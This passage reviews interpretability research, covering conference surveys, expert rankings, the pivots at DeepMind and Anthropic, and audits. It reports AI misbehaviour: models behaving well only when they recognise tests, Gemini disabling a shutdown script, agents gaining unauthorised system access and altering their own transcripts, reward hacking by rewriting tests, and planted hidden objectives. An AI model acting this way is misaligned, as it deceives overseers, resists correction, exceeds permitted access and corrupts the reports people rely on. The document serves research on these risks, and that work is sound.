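Moshkovitz and colleagues examined what researchers present at three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They searched the abstracts of papers from 2023 and 2024, and from ICLR 2025, for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the 617 papers that were mainly about explaining models and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether the paper claimed to propose a new method.

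It found that 77% did. Only 11% claimed to give a formal definition of what they were trying to achieve, although about 20% emphasised theory. Some 56% claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful, and 11% claimed to have run a user study. These figures are based on what the papers claimed, so a weak faithfulness test counts as much as a good one.

To check the language model, Moshkovitz and colleagues answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be from about 70% to 96%. Errors matter most for small percentages, so the 11% figures are less certain than the 77%. If the language model wrongly answered "yes" 12% of the time, it would report user studies in 12% of papers even if none had run one. False "yes" answers can't be that common on every question, since it found speech applications in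 fewer than 1% of papers.

User studies are rare by either count. The 11% figure is much higher than the 0.7% that Suh and colleagues found, but their search covered a far wider range of papers.

The most common topic was explanation by concepts, with 31% of papers. This includes work on sparse autoencoders, so it overlaps with mechanistic interpretability, which came second with 19%. Feature attribution had 18%. The share of papers on mechanistic interpretability grew from one year to the next at all three conferences: from 18% to 23% at NeurIPS, from 8% to 17% at ICML and from 20% to 30% at ICLR.

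### What people use

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post hoc explanations in a project. Their choices differed from the topics of the papers:

| Kind of explanation | Share of papers mainly about it | Share of respondents who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-based | 31% | 29% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 12% |
| Feature attribution | 18% | 71% |
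| Data attribution | 3% | 9% |

The 24 people who used feature attribution named 16 techniques. Of all survey respondents, 53% chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47% because it was popular. Only 29% mentioned rigorous research. A new method without good software may therefore attract few users, even if it performs well in tests.

About three-quarters said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. This is weak evidence that the explanations worked, because people who found them useful may have been more willing to answer, and only four respondents had tested theirs in a user study. Another nine people used only models that are interpretable by design. Seven said this had helped significantly and two said moderately, but nine enthusiastic users are too few to settle the debate over interpretable models.

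The sample also provides little evidence about companies, since only six of the 34 respondents worked in industry, while 24 worked in universities. This may help explain why so few gave regulatory compliance as a goal. Even if the 34 were a random sample, the true share using feature attribution could be from 54% to 83%.

### Foundations before more methods

From these results, Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field was wrong to build methods before deciding what they should achieve. The group, which includes Rudin, has researchers from both industry (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, eBay and Bosch) and universities (Harvard, Duke and Rutgers).

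One of their examples is the width setting in LIME. Changing it could move the credit for the refused applicant's income from +5 to almost 0, and LIME's definition doesn't specify which number is right. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem with the penalty that controls how many dictionary items are active. Counterfactuals do better, because "the smallest change that would have altered the decision" is a goal people can state precisely and test.

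An explanation can meet a precise goal and still not help anyone, so Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to check their automatic measures against human performance on a particular task. For instance, many papers assume that shorter explanations are better. A lender could test this by giving its loan officers explanations of different lengths and counting how many bad scores they catch. If shorter explanations helped, developers could use length as an easy measure of the quality of explanations for loan officers, though not necessarily for applicants.

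They also offer a checklist for papers. A paper should define its goal, make claims that an experiment could refute, test faithfulness, describe a real use, and evaluate the explanation with its intended users. They accept that few papers could do all five.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider three objections:

- **Existing methods may be too flawed to build on.** They reply that foundations don't have to consist of theorems about today's methods. Clear goals and tests would apply to future methods too.
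- **New methods can help practitioners now, while foundations could take years.** They accept that quick experiments have value, but expect good principles to save more effort in the long run by steering researchers away from dead ends.
- **Deep learning succeeded before anyone had a theory of it.** They reply that deep learning researchers could see that they were making progress, because accuracy rose on benchmarks that everyone shared. Explanation research has no such signal, so more methods may only add to the confusion.

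The last reply is convincing, but it supports better tests more than better definitions. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves list creating an equivalent of ImageNet, the benchmark that drove progress in image recognition, among the field's open problems. They mainly criticize methods that claim to help somebody, and exempt research on a network's internals done only for scientific understanding.

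### Certifying the output instead

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), written by more than 40 researchers, mostly from universities, goes much further and argues that attempts to reform post hoc explanation could make the confusion worse. Like Rudin, the group argues that a post hoc explanation can't match a black box completely.

Rudin concludes that people should use readable models for important decisions. Afroogh and colleagues instead prioritize verification, in which qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. They distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, depending on a system because it performs consistently. In their view, a doctor can rely on a well-tested model without understanding how it works, much as medical device regulators already allow.

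They would add research on the scientific foundations of AI, on systems adapted to particular groups of users, and on the technical internals of models. Research on internals should explain how a model works, without claiming that this also explains the world.

Verification is hard in the cases where people most want explanations. A lender sees repayments only from the people it accepted, so it never learns whether those it refused would have repaid. The pneumonia model would have done well in a test against hospital records, and researchers noticed the problem with asthma only because another method had learned rules they could read. Certification also wouldn't tell an applicant why the lender refused her, and the law may require the lender to give its reasons.

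The proposal is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Afroogh and colleagues criticise explanations meant to win users' trust, but accept that the same tools can be useful for debugging, which is what many firms use them for. They also say that the DARPA programme made readable models something of an afterthought. This may no longer be true, at least in universities. Gemini judged that about twice as many of the conference papers were mainly about models interpretable by design as were mainly about post hoc explanations.

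### Repairing the methods or taking networks apart

A more optimistic group wants to fix existing methods. In the manifesto *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) list 27 open problems in nine categories, from explaining generative models to limiting the harm that explanations can do, and propose possible solutions for each. The researchers come from computer science, philosophy, psychology and law.

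Longo and colleagues suggest addressing the weaknesses of feature attribution by running several methods and combining their results by vote. This might cancel out some random errors, but when methods disagree because they measure different things, a vote would only mix those measurements. They also suggest listing possible explanations with a plausibility for each, which seems more useful because a developer could test them one by one.

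Voting also can't supply information that every method leaves out. Longo and colleagues describe a heat map that highlights a 20-year-old's teeth as the reason a model called her a young adult. The map doesn't show whether the model responded to the whiteness of her teeth or to her smile, and a second heat map of the same area wouldn't either.

They are also concerned about the lack of user studies, and cite a review in which only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactuals had tested them with people. One remedy they propose is to supplement human participants with simulated ones. That would be cheaper, but a simulated loan officer behaves as its designers expect loan officers to behave, and the experiments with people have repeatedly surprised researchers.

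Longo and colleagues also considered mechanistic interpretability promising, although in 2023 its successes came mainly from small models. In January 2025, a review by Sharkey and colleagues set out an agenda for the field. The agenda is only partly academic, because the researchers work at universities, non-profit groups and companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Researchers break a network into parts, describe what each part does, and then test whether the descriptions are right. The first step is still unsolved because nobody has a satisfactory definition of a part.

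Sparse autoencoders were the leading tool for this step, but Sharkey and colleagues list many problems with them. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with versions rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million items, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing. The penalty on active items can also distort the dictionary. If it has one item for words beginning with "e" and another for "elephant", training can reduce the number of active items by keeping the first one inactive for "elephant". The label "begins with e" would then be wrong for that word. Even a perfect dictionary would describe only the activations, not the calculations that produce them.

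Sharkey and colleagues recommend using interpretability for tasks where other methods are weakest, such as auditing models for dangerous reasoning and finding the causes of unexpected behaviour. They see less advantage in using it to control what models do, since most machine learning research is already about that.

### Where these agendas conflict

Researchers disagree most sharply over whether they can make progress without clear concepts. Sharkey and colleagues want better foundations too, but think even confused concepts can be useful in practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues expect more work that relies on such concepts to deepen the confusion.

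Sparse autoencoders provide evidence for both views. Bhalla and colleagues used them to predict what preference training would teach a model, although nobody can say exactly what an item in an autoencoder's dictionary represents. But researchers spent years improving these dictionaries before comparisons such as *AxBench* showed that much simpler tools were better at steering models and detecting known concepts. In both cases, researchers learned how useful the method was by testing it on a practical task, and such tests seem more urgent than agreeing on definitions.

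Sharkey and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that experts can certify an AI system from its outputs alone. Any set of tests is finite, and a model may behave differently in situations the tests don't cover. A capable model might also recognise a test and do badly on purpose to hide what it can do. This is a serious problem for general language models, but it matters much less for a loan model with a few fixed inputs, which a lender can test on thousands of past cases.

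A mathematical proof would avoid the limits of testing by showing that a model has some property for every input in a given range, such as never giving a person a worse score just because they have less debt. But Sharkey and colleagues say that proving important properties of large, general models is well beyond current interpretability methods. Researchers had done it only for very small networks, and with great difficulty.

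Longo and colleagues disagree with Afroogh and colleagues about whether methods for explaining black boxes are worth repairing. The evidence so far favours repairing them for some purposes and replacing them for others. LIME succeeded at finding a fault when it exposed a classifier that relied on message headers. Experiments on people who receive advice from a model, the closest equivalents to loan officers, give much less reason to keep improving the same kind of explanation for loan officers.

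### How experts rank the topics

Other researchers have asked experts to rank these topics against the rest of AI safety research. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 53 experts between December 2024 and March 2025 for *Expert Survey*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. About half of those who gave their background were academics.

The experts rated research areas from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. Importance meant that solving the area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant that another $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings and used the result to rank the 76 areas with enough answers.

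| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 13 |
| Changing early training to make models more interpretable | 4.00 | 3.80 | 27 |
| Explainability | 4.00 | 3.43 | 40 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 54 |
| Interpretability foundations | 3.38 | 3.43 | 55 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 60 |

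The experts preferred testing and using interpretability methods to working on foundations or analysing the components of networks. This fits Moshkovitz and colleagues' call for better evaluation, but not the priority they give to definitions. The experts agreed more about validating and applying interpretability than about most other topics, and less about feature and circuit analysis.

Only 5 to 11 people rated each area in the table, so one or two different answers could have moved an area many places in the ranking. The definitions also favoured work on disasters, and an unfair credit model would rarely meet the threshold for importance. Too few experts rated the areas on fairness and accountability for O'Brien and colleagues to include them.

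*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an earlier set of interviews with AI safety experts, found the most enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, tests of models' outputs, and research on governance. The two projects asked different people different questions, so their results can't establish whether experts lost interest in mechanistic interpretability within a year.

### Universities and companies compared

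Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared the publications of six American universities with those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the credit among those institutions.

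| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |
| Share of papers on safety and reliability | 12% | 16% |
| Papers that mention medical settings | 53 | 9 |
| Papers that mention finance | 36 | 9 |

The universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies, but other researchers cited the companies' papers far more often. The companies' safety research focused on testing models and training them to behave as intended. Universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Neither group published much about using AI in areas such as medicine and finance, or about risks such as misinformation.

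Interpretability was only one of eight kinds of safety research in the comparison, so these totals don't show who leads in it. Search terms such as "language model" and "GPT" would also exclude most research on explaining credit scores or hospital records. Citation counts partly measure how many people use a company's models. Still, the comparison shows that a few companies strongly influence which questions other researchers take up about language models.

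### Why universities favour new methods

Academic careers depend on publications, and reviewers can easily recognise a new method as a contribution. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to give the same credit to a well-defined problem or a careful evaluation. They haven't shown that reviewers cause the shortage of such work, but researchers who need publications would have good reason to propose new methods instead.

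User studies also take more time and money than automatic tests. A researcher can run a faithfulness test overnight, while a study with doctors requires ethical approval, recruitment and payment. Customs in each part of the field probably matter too. Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at small samples of papers from two other conferences in 2025, one on computer vision and one on language, and found that about 19% and 20% claimed a user study. That is nearly twice the share at the three main conferences, even though people are no cheaper to recruit for the other two.

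The main obstacle to research on large models is lack of access. Companies have records of how people use their models and where the models fail, but they rarely share them. Strauss and colleagues point out that the records could expose a company to lawsuits. They propose giving approved academics limited samples and auditors fuller access, with legal protection for companies that take part. They also found surprisingly few papers written jointly by the universities and the companies, though such collaboration could give academics some access.

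Studying a model's internals can take a lot of computing power even when its parameters are public. Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, with 4,096 activations per token at each layer. A sparse autoencoder with 65,536 dictionary items needs about 537 million parameters for one layer, mostly in its two large matrices. Training one for each of the 32 layers would take about 17 billion parameters in total, roughly twice as many as the model itself has.

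Free tools have removed much of the work and expense of this research. TransformerLens, a software library, lets researchers read and replace the activations of many open models with a few lines of code, so a student can try activation patching in an afternoon. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of sparse autoencoders already trained on its open Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia, a public website, shows which texts activate each dictionary item and lets visitors use the items to steer a model.

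Such tools also let outsiders check a laboratory's methods. *AxBench*, a paper mostly by Stanford researchers, used dictionaries from Gemma Scope in its comparison. But by making some research easy, the tools probably also influence what academics study, just as good documentation influenced which methods the survey's respondents used. Neither these tools nor NDIF can give researchers access to the internals of the most capable commercial models.

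## What do the laboratories building the largest models want from interpretability?

The companies that train the most capable models have access to those models' internals. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mostly work on the newest of the six purposes, overseeing capable AI systems. They want to know whether a model has aims its makers did not intend, and whether it will behave as well in use as it does in tests. For years their most ambitious plan was to understand a network completely. Google DeepMind's team stopped treating this as its main goal in December 2025, and Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later.

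### Turning a network back into source code

Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, originally saw four ways the work could make advanced AI safer. The most important, according to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, was auditing. A laboratory would inspect a finished model before releasing it and would get a second chance to fix any problem it found.

An audit like that has to reveal problems nobody thought to test for, which is a reason to want a complete account of the model. In 2021, Anthropic researchers compared the task to turning a compiled program back into "human-readable source code", in a passage that testingthewaters quotes. They hoped this would explain known safety problems, reveal new ones, and perhaps even anticipate problems in future models. Lindsey says Anthropic's team planned to break networks into interpretable components and then work out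 how the components interact. Sparse autoencoders were an attempt at the first step, and attribution graphs at the second.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a more limited goal in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He imagined something like a brain scan that would show whether a model tended to lie or seek power. Developers would fix any problems it found and then scan the model again. He chose such an early date because he thought extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, well before interpretability would mature at its normal pace.

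Finding a model's problems doesn't require fully reverse engineering it, just as a brain scan can find a tumour without explaining how the brain works. But it is hard to tell whether anyone has reached this goal, because nobody has a list of all the problems a model has. Researchers can plant problems and count how many a method finds, but a method that finds nine out of ten planted problems might still do much worse on those that arise by accident.

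### Google DeepMind's change of course

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explained its new direction in a short talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), and in a longer post written with colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team wants to help ensure a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and it especially values work that would help in the next two to five.

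The change came partly because models had become more interesting to study. Some now detect safety tests or exploit flaws in how they are scored. Researchers have also become better at planting such behaviour in models, which lets them check their methods against a known answer.

The other reason was disappointment with the ambitious programme. Dictionaries of concepts still make errors when they rebuild activations, and the team sees no sign that these errors will disappear. When a researcher switches off one component of a network, others may compensate, which makes the component look less important than it was. Agents are harder still to interpret because their behaviour depends on long chains of randomly chosen words, tool calls and replies.

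The team thinks it wasted time on sparse autoencoders in 2024. It measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations with only a few dictionary items. Nobody knew how low the error had to be before a dictionary became useful, so the team couldn't tell from a better score whether the research was making progress. It learned much more by trying to use the dictionaries.

The team therefore recommends starting with a long-term goal and choosing a task on today's models that would show progress towards it. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from acting differently in tests, the task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. Researchers should try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. They can still explore out of curiosity, but the team suggests stopping after about two weeks to look for a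 task that would confirm what they have found.

The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, when the rate of bad behaviour on the company's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's group found a direction in the model's activations for this recognition by comparing a single pair of contrasting prompts, then subtracted it while the model ran.

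When the model was less aware of being tested, it behaved badly about 8% of the time. Directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this much simpler one. The 8% does not estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the tests present it with unusual temptations. The subtraction could also have changed the model's behaviour in other ways, and the DeepMind team considers ruling out such side effects a central difficulty. Even so, the result showed that the 0% was no reason for confidence.

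In another case, the researchers didn't need the model's internals. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and told it that it would be shut down if it asked for the next one. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, though its behavior looked like a wish to survive. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

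The team's list of research areas follows from cases like these:

- **Explaining misbehaviour.** If a model does something harmful, the laboratory needs to know whether it was scheming or merely confused.
- **Monitoring.** Probes are cheap enough to watch a model constantly, and more expensive methods can investigate what they flag.
- **Supporting other safety work.** Researchers can keep tests informative when models recognise them, or compare a model before and after safety training to see what it learned.
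- **Influencing training.** Changing activations during training may affect which lesson a model draws from its data, although better data is often a simpler solution.
- **Following long reasoning.** Most existing methods study how a model produces one token, while many important decisions now take thousands.
- **Automation.** AI agents may be able to do much of the investigation.

One method for long reasoning needs only text. A researcher stops the model's reasoning just before a particular sentence and lets the model finish it 100 times, then does the same from just after the sentence. The sentence's importance for an outcome is

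P(outcome | reasoning up to and including the sentence) − P(outcome | reasoning before it)

Suppose the lender's language model refuses an applicant in 30 of the first 100 runs and 80 of the second 100. The sentence raised the probability of refusal by about 50 percentage points, far more than random variation would explain.

### Anthropic's change of course

Lindsey announced Anthropic's new priorities on 3 December 2026. The team now favours research that is likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It focuses on monitoring models for misaligned thinking that they don't put into words, and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and how they generalise from their training.

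The basic research also has a practical purpose, which is to help laboratories predict before training whether their data is likely to teach a model what they intend. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values and behaviour, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character, for example, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

| | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Anthropic, December 2026 |
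|---|---|---|
| Earlier aim | Complete reverse engineering | Full understanding of a network's mechanisms |
| When the work should pay off | Within about 10 years, preferably sooner | Now, or within 6 to 18 months |
| Main reasons | Slow progress on the earlier aim, and more interesting behaviour to study | Safety work that already needs interpretability, including monitoring and investigations |
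| New priorities | Explaining misbehaviour, monitoring, supporting other safety work, influencing training, long reasoning, automation | Monitoring unspoken misalignment, finding root causes, basic science of cognition and generalisation |

The teams also differed in how they worked, at least in 2025. Nanda's team at DeepMind wanted a measurable task to guide most projects. According to the team's post, Lindsey found such tasks useful for confirming a result at the end, but not very helpful during the research. Lindsey's group preferred to take a puzzling behaviour and try many tools until they understood it. Nanda's team admired the results but doubted that most researchers could work so freely without getting lost.

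### Models that write down less of their reasoning

Much of the urgency in Anthropic's announcement comes from concern about chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Reading this text is one way laboratories watch for dangerous plans. METR found that this works well when the model can't do a task without working through it in writing. If models can do more of the work in their activations, they won't have to write as much of it down.

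The two most recent examples are Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Suppose the lender's old language model had to write out an applicant's debts before it could add them up. A supervisor could see if it counted one twice. A newer model might add them internally and write only "debt is too high". The supervisor could then no longer see if it had made that mistake, even if the model wasn't hiding anything.

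These findings concern what models can do without writing and how much their writing reveals. They don't show that either model is concealing harmful plans, but they make it riskier to rely on written reasoning alone and strengthen the case for white-box monitoring, which inspects activations directly. The DeepMind team expects the problem to get worse because it thinks developers will probably move to models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words.

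### Incidents that needed explaining

In 2026, laboratories also had to investigate harm to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, reported by the company on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to such systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests without their usual safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions in a separate test, for which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

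Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The right fix depends on whether a model represented the systems as real or as part of a simulated exercise when it acted. Developers might teach it to check whether systems are real, but that would not help if it had already represented them as real. The same commands could fit either explanation, which is why Lindsey considers such questions natural ones for interpretability.

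OpenAI's most serious incident shows what investigators can do without interpretability. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out what had happened. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used. METR found that agents had made small alterations to about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

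Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. The main model was a research version that the investigators could not run, and OpenAI told METR that its researchers couldn't run it either. Keeping the model would have mattered more than recording its activations at the time, because anyone with the parameters and an accurate transcript can recompute the activations by feeding the text back in.

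OpenAI's current system for monitoring written reasoning was not running during the incident, so the incident does not show that reading text fails. The company says the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Henry supports such monitoring but argues that a record written by the agents under investigation is not enough. He also accepts that existing interpretability tools struggle with long episodes involving many agents, so access to the model might not have explained everything.

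### Searching for a hidden aim

The correct answer is rarely known in real incidents, so researchers also practise on models with planted faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue whatever it had learned reward models prefer. The model also exploited biases that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used the same fault to test natural language autoencoders.

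Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to bring out odd behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not find the aim.

The result supports giving auditors more access than a chat window. But the three successful teams had access to both the model's internals and the data, so comparing them with the fourth team can't show how much the internals contributed. A laboratory could have the data searched without doing any interpretability. With only one planted fault and four teams, luck and skill also matter.

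Later trials replaced human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. In the trial by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, reading activations as text helped agents without access to the training data, though they still missed the cause in most attempts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of faults. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or flattering the user, which it does not disclose when asked. Interpretability tools sometimes helped the auditing agent, but it did best with tools that used another language model to generate varied prompts. Some tools revealed useful evidence on their own but did little for the agent, which did not always use them well.

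No single kind of tool worked best across these results. Varied prompts can expose a behaviour that appears in conversation, while internal tools are more likely to help when the behaviour is rare or the model detects that it is being tested. The planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, because researchers usually create them with brief extra training that changes little else.

### Probes for reward hacking

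A laboratory can use a probe once it knows what it is looking for. In September 2026, Goodfire presented activation probes for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rather than doing the task. For example, a coding agent might rewrite a test so that faulty code passes. Reward hacking is a good target for a probe because it is common enough to supply labelled examples, and because developers run too many training tasks to have a large model read every transcript.

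A probe can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model hacks 1 run in 1,000, and that a probe catches 90% of these runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 runs, it would flag 90 correctly and 999 wrongly, so only about one alarm in twelve would be right. The probe would still be useful for selecting runs for a slower check, which would have to cover about 1,100 transcripts instead of 100,000, but it would be a poor basis for shutting an agent down automatically.

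Probes require labelled examples, so Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using single neurons as detectors instead in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons by the texts that activate them and by their effect on the output, without labels or extra training. On open models, the neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than a trained classifier.

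The neurons did better at other tasks. Steering models with them worked about as well as using trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that had received extra training. Shone and Dunlap also studied "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who looked only at the model's lower test score could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.

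### The case for full understanding

Some researchers think the field is giving up too soon. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the weight-sparse language models, replied to the DeepMind team within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs, which often works but shows less of what the program is doing than a proper debugger would. The difference matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it only acts honestly while being watched. Gao also expects real understanding to carry over to future models better than tricks that work on current ones.

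Gao's own research provides some support. Researchers found complete circuits for simple tasks in small sparse models and used one to predict a failure. The DeepMind team acknowledges progress on models built to be readable, but sees no sign that the methods will become efficient enough to use on the most capable models.

Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, defended the ambitious aim in a 2026 essay. Goodfire recently claimed that neurons are already fairly readable. If that is right, the aim would be easier to reach, because researchers would no longer need a separate dictionary to find a network's parts. Shone and Dunlap reach a similar view in a companion piece. They describe a neuron as adding a fixed direction to the activations, multiplied by how active the neuron is, and found that one neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once. But testingthewaters points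 out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether Goodfire's techniques would work on commercial models with secret designs. Even with a readable list of parts, researchers would still have the harder job of explaining how millions of them work together.

One reader of the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. It thinks too many in the field already do, because researchers enjoy that work most.

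The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers should "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric" rather than seek a middle ground. It also warns that a tool that describes activations in words can invent the thoughts a safety team wants to monitor. The warning is justified, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false details in their tool's output. But they confirmed their main findings with other methods, so researchers who seek only partial understanding need not rely on a single tool.

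Much of the dispute depends on what a laboratory needs to show. Partial methods have several times given researchers good evidence that a model has a particular fault, but showing that it has no dangerous faults would require something much closer to a complete account of the model. The DeepMind team deliberately avoids goals that depend on proving that a model is free of dangerous faults. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, summarised him as thinking that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". In its post, the team is less definite. It describes full reverse engineering as one bet among several and does not rule out that it could succeed with more time and money.

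If Nanda is right, no laboratory will soon be able to certify a model as safe by examining its internals. Gao doesn't promise that soon either, so neither offers a substitute for testing and monitoring the models companies are releasing now.

### Interpretability as a business

Laboratories can also buy this expertise. Goodfire began with Ember, an online service that let customers read and steer the dictionary items of open language models. It has since used its methods to find faults in training data and to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in DNA. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in its April 2025 funding round.

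The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. A purchase would give OpenAI a team with experience of both ambitious and practical research, and control over what that team publishes. Smaller companies and universities might lose an independent supplier they can learn from.

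### Letting outsiders in

Outside assessors could check a laboratory's claims about its models if given enough access. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Altman promised that OpenAI would give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for assessors ten days later. One was that assessors should give the company time to fix what they found before publishing it.

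On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They are METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research (which studies whether models scheme against their developers) and Transluce (which builds tools for understanding AI systems). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

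Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether training encourages this. They will also ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning involved, which bears directly on the concern about GPT-6 Astra. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will review OpenAI's own alignment tests and judge how well the tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

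NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot's access as much more restrictive than an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge. Anthropic has gone further with one organisation, announcing in October that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

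Delaying or redacting a report can be legitimate, because a full account of a weakness could help someone exploit it before the company repairs it. But readers may then not see the evidence that most affected the assessor's conclusion. Goodfire's position is especially awkward because it is assessing a company that has discussed buying it, and it has received money from that company's main rival. OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work, so it can tell readers if restrictions on access weakened its findings.
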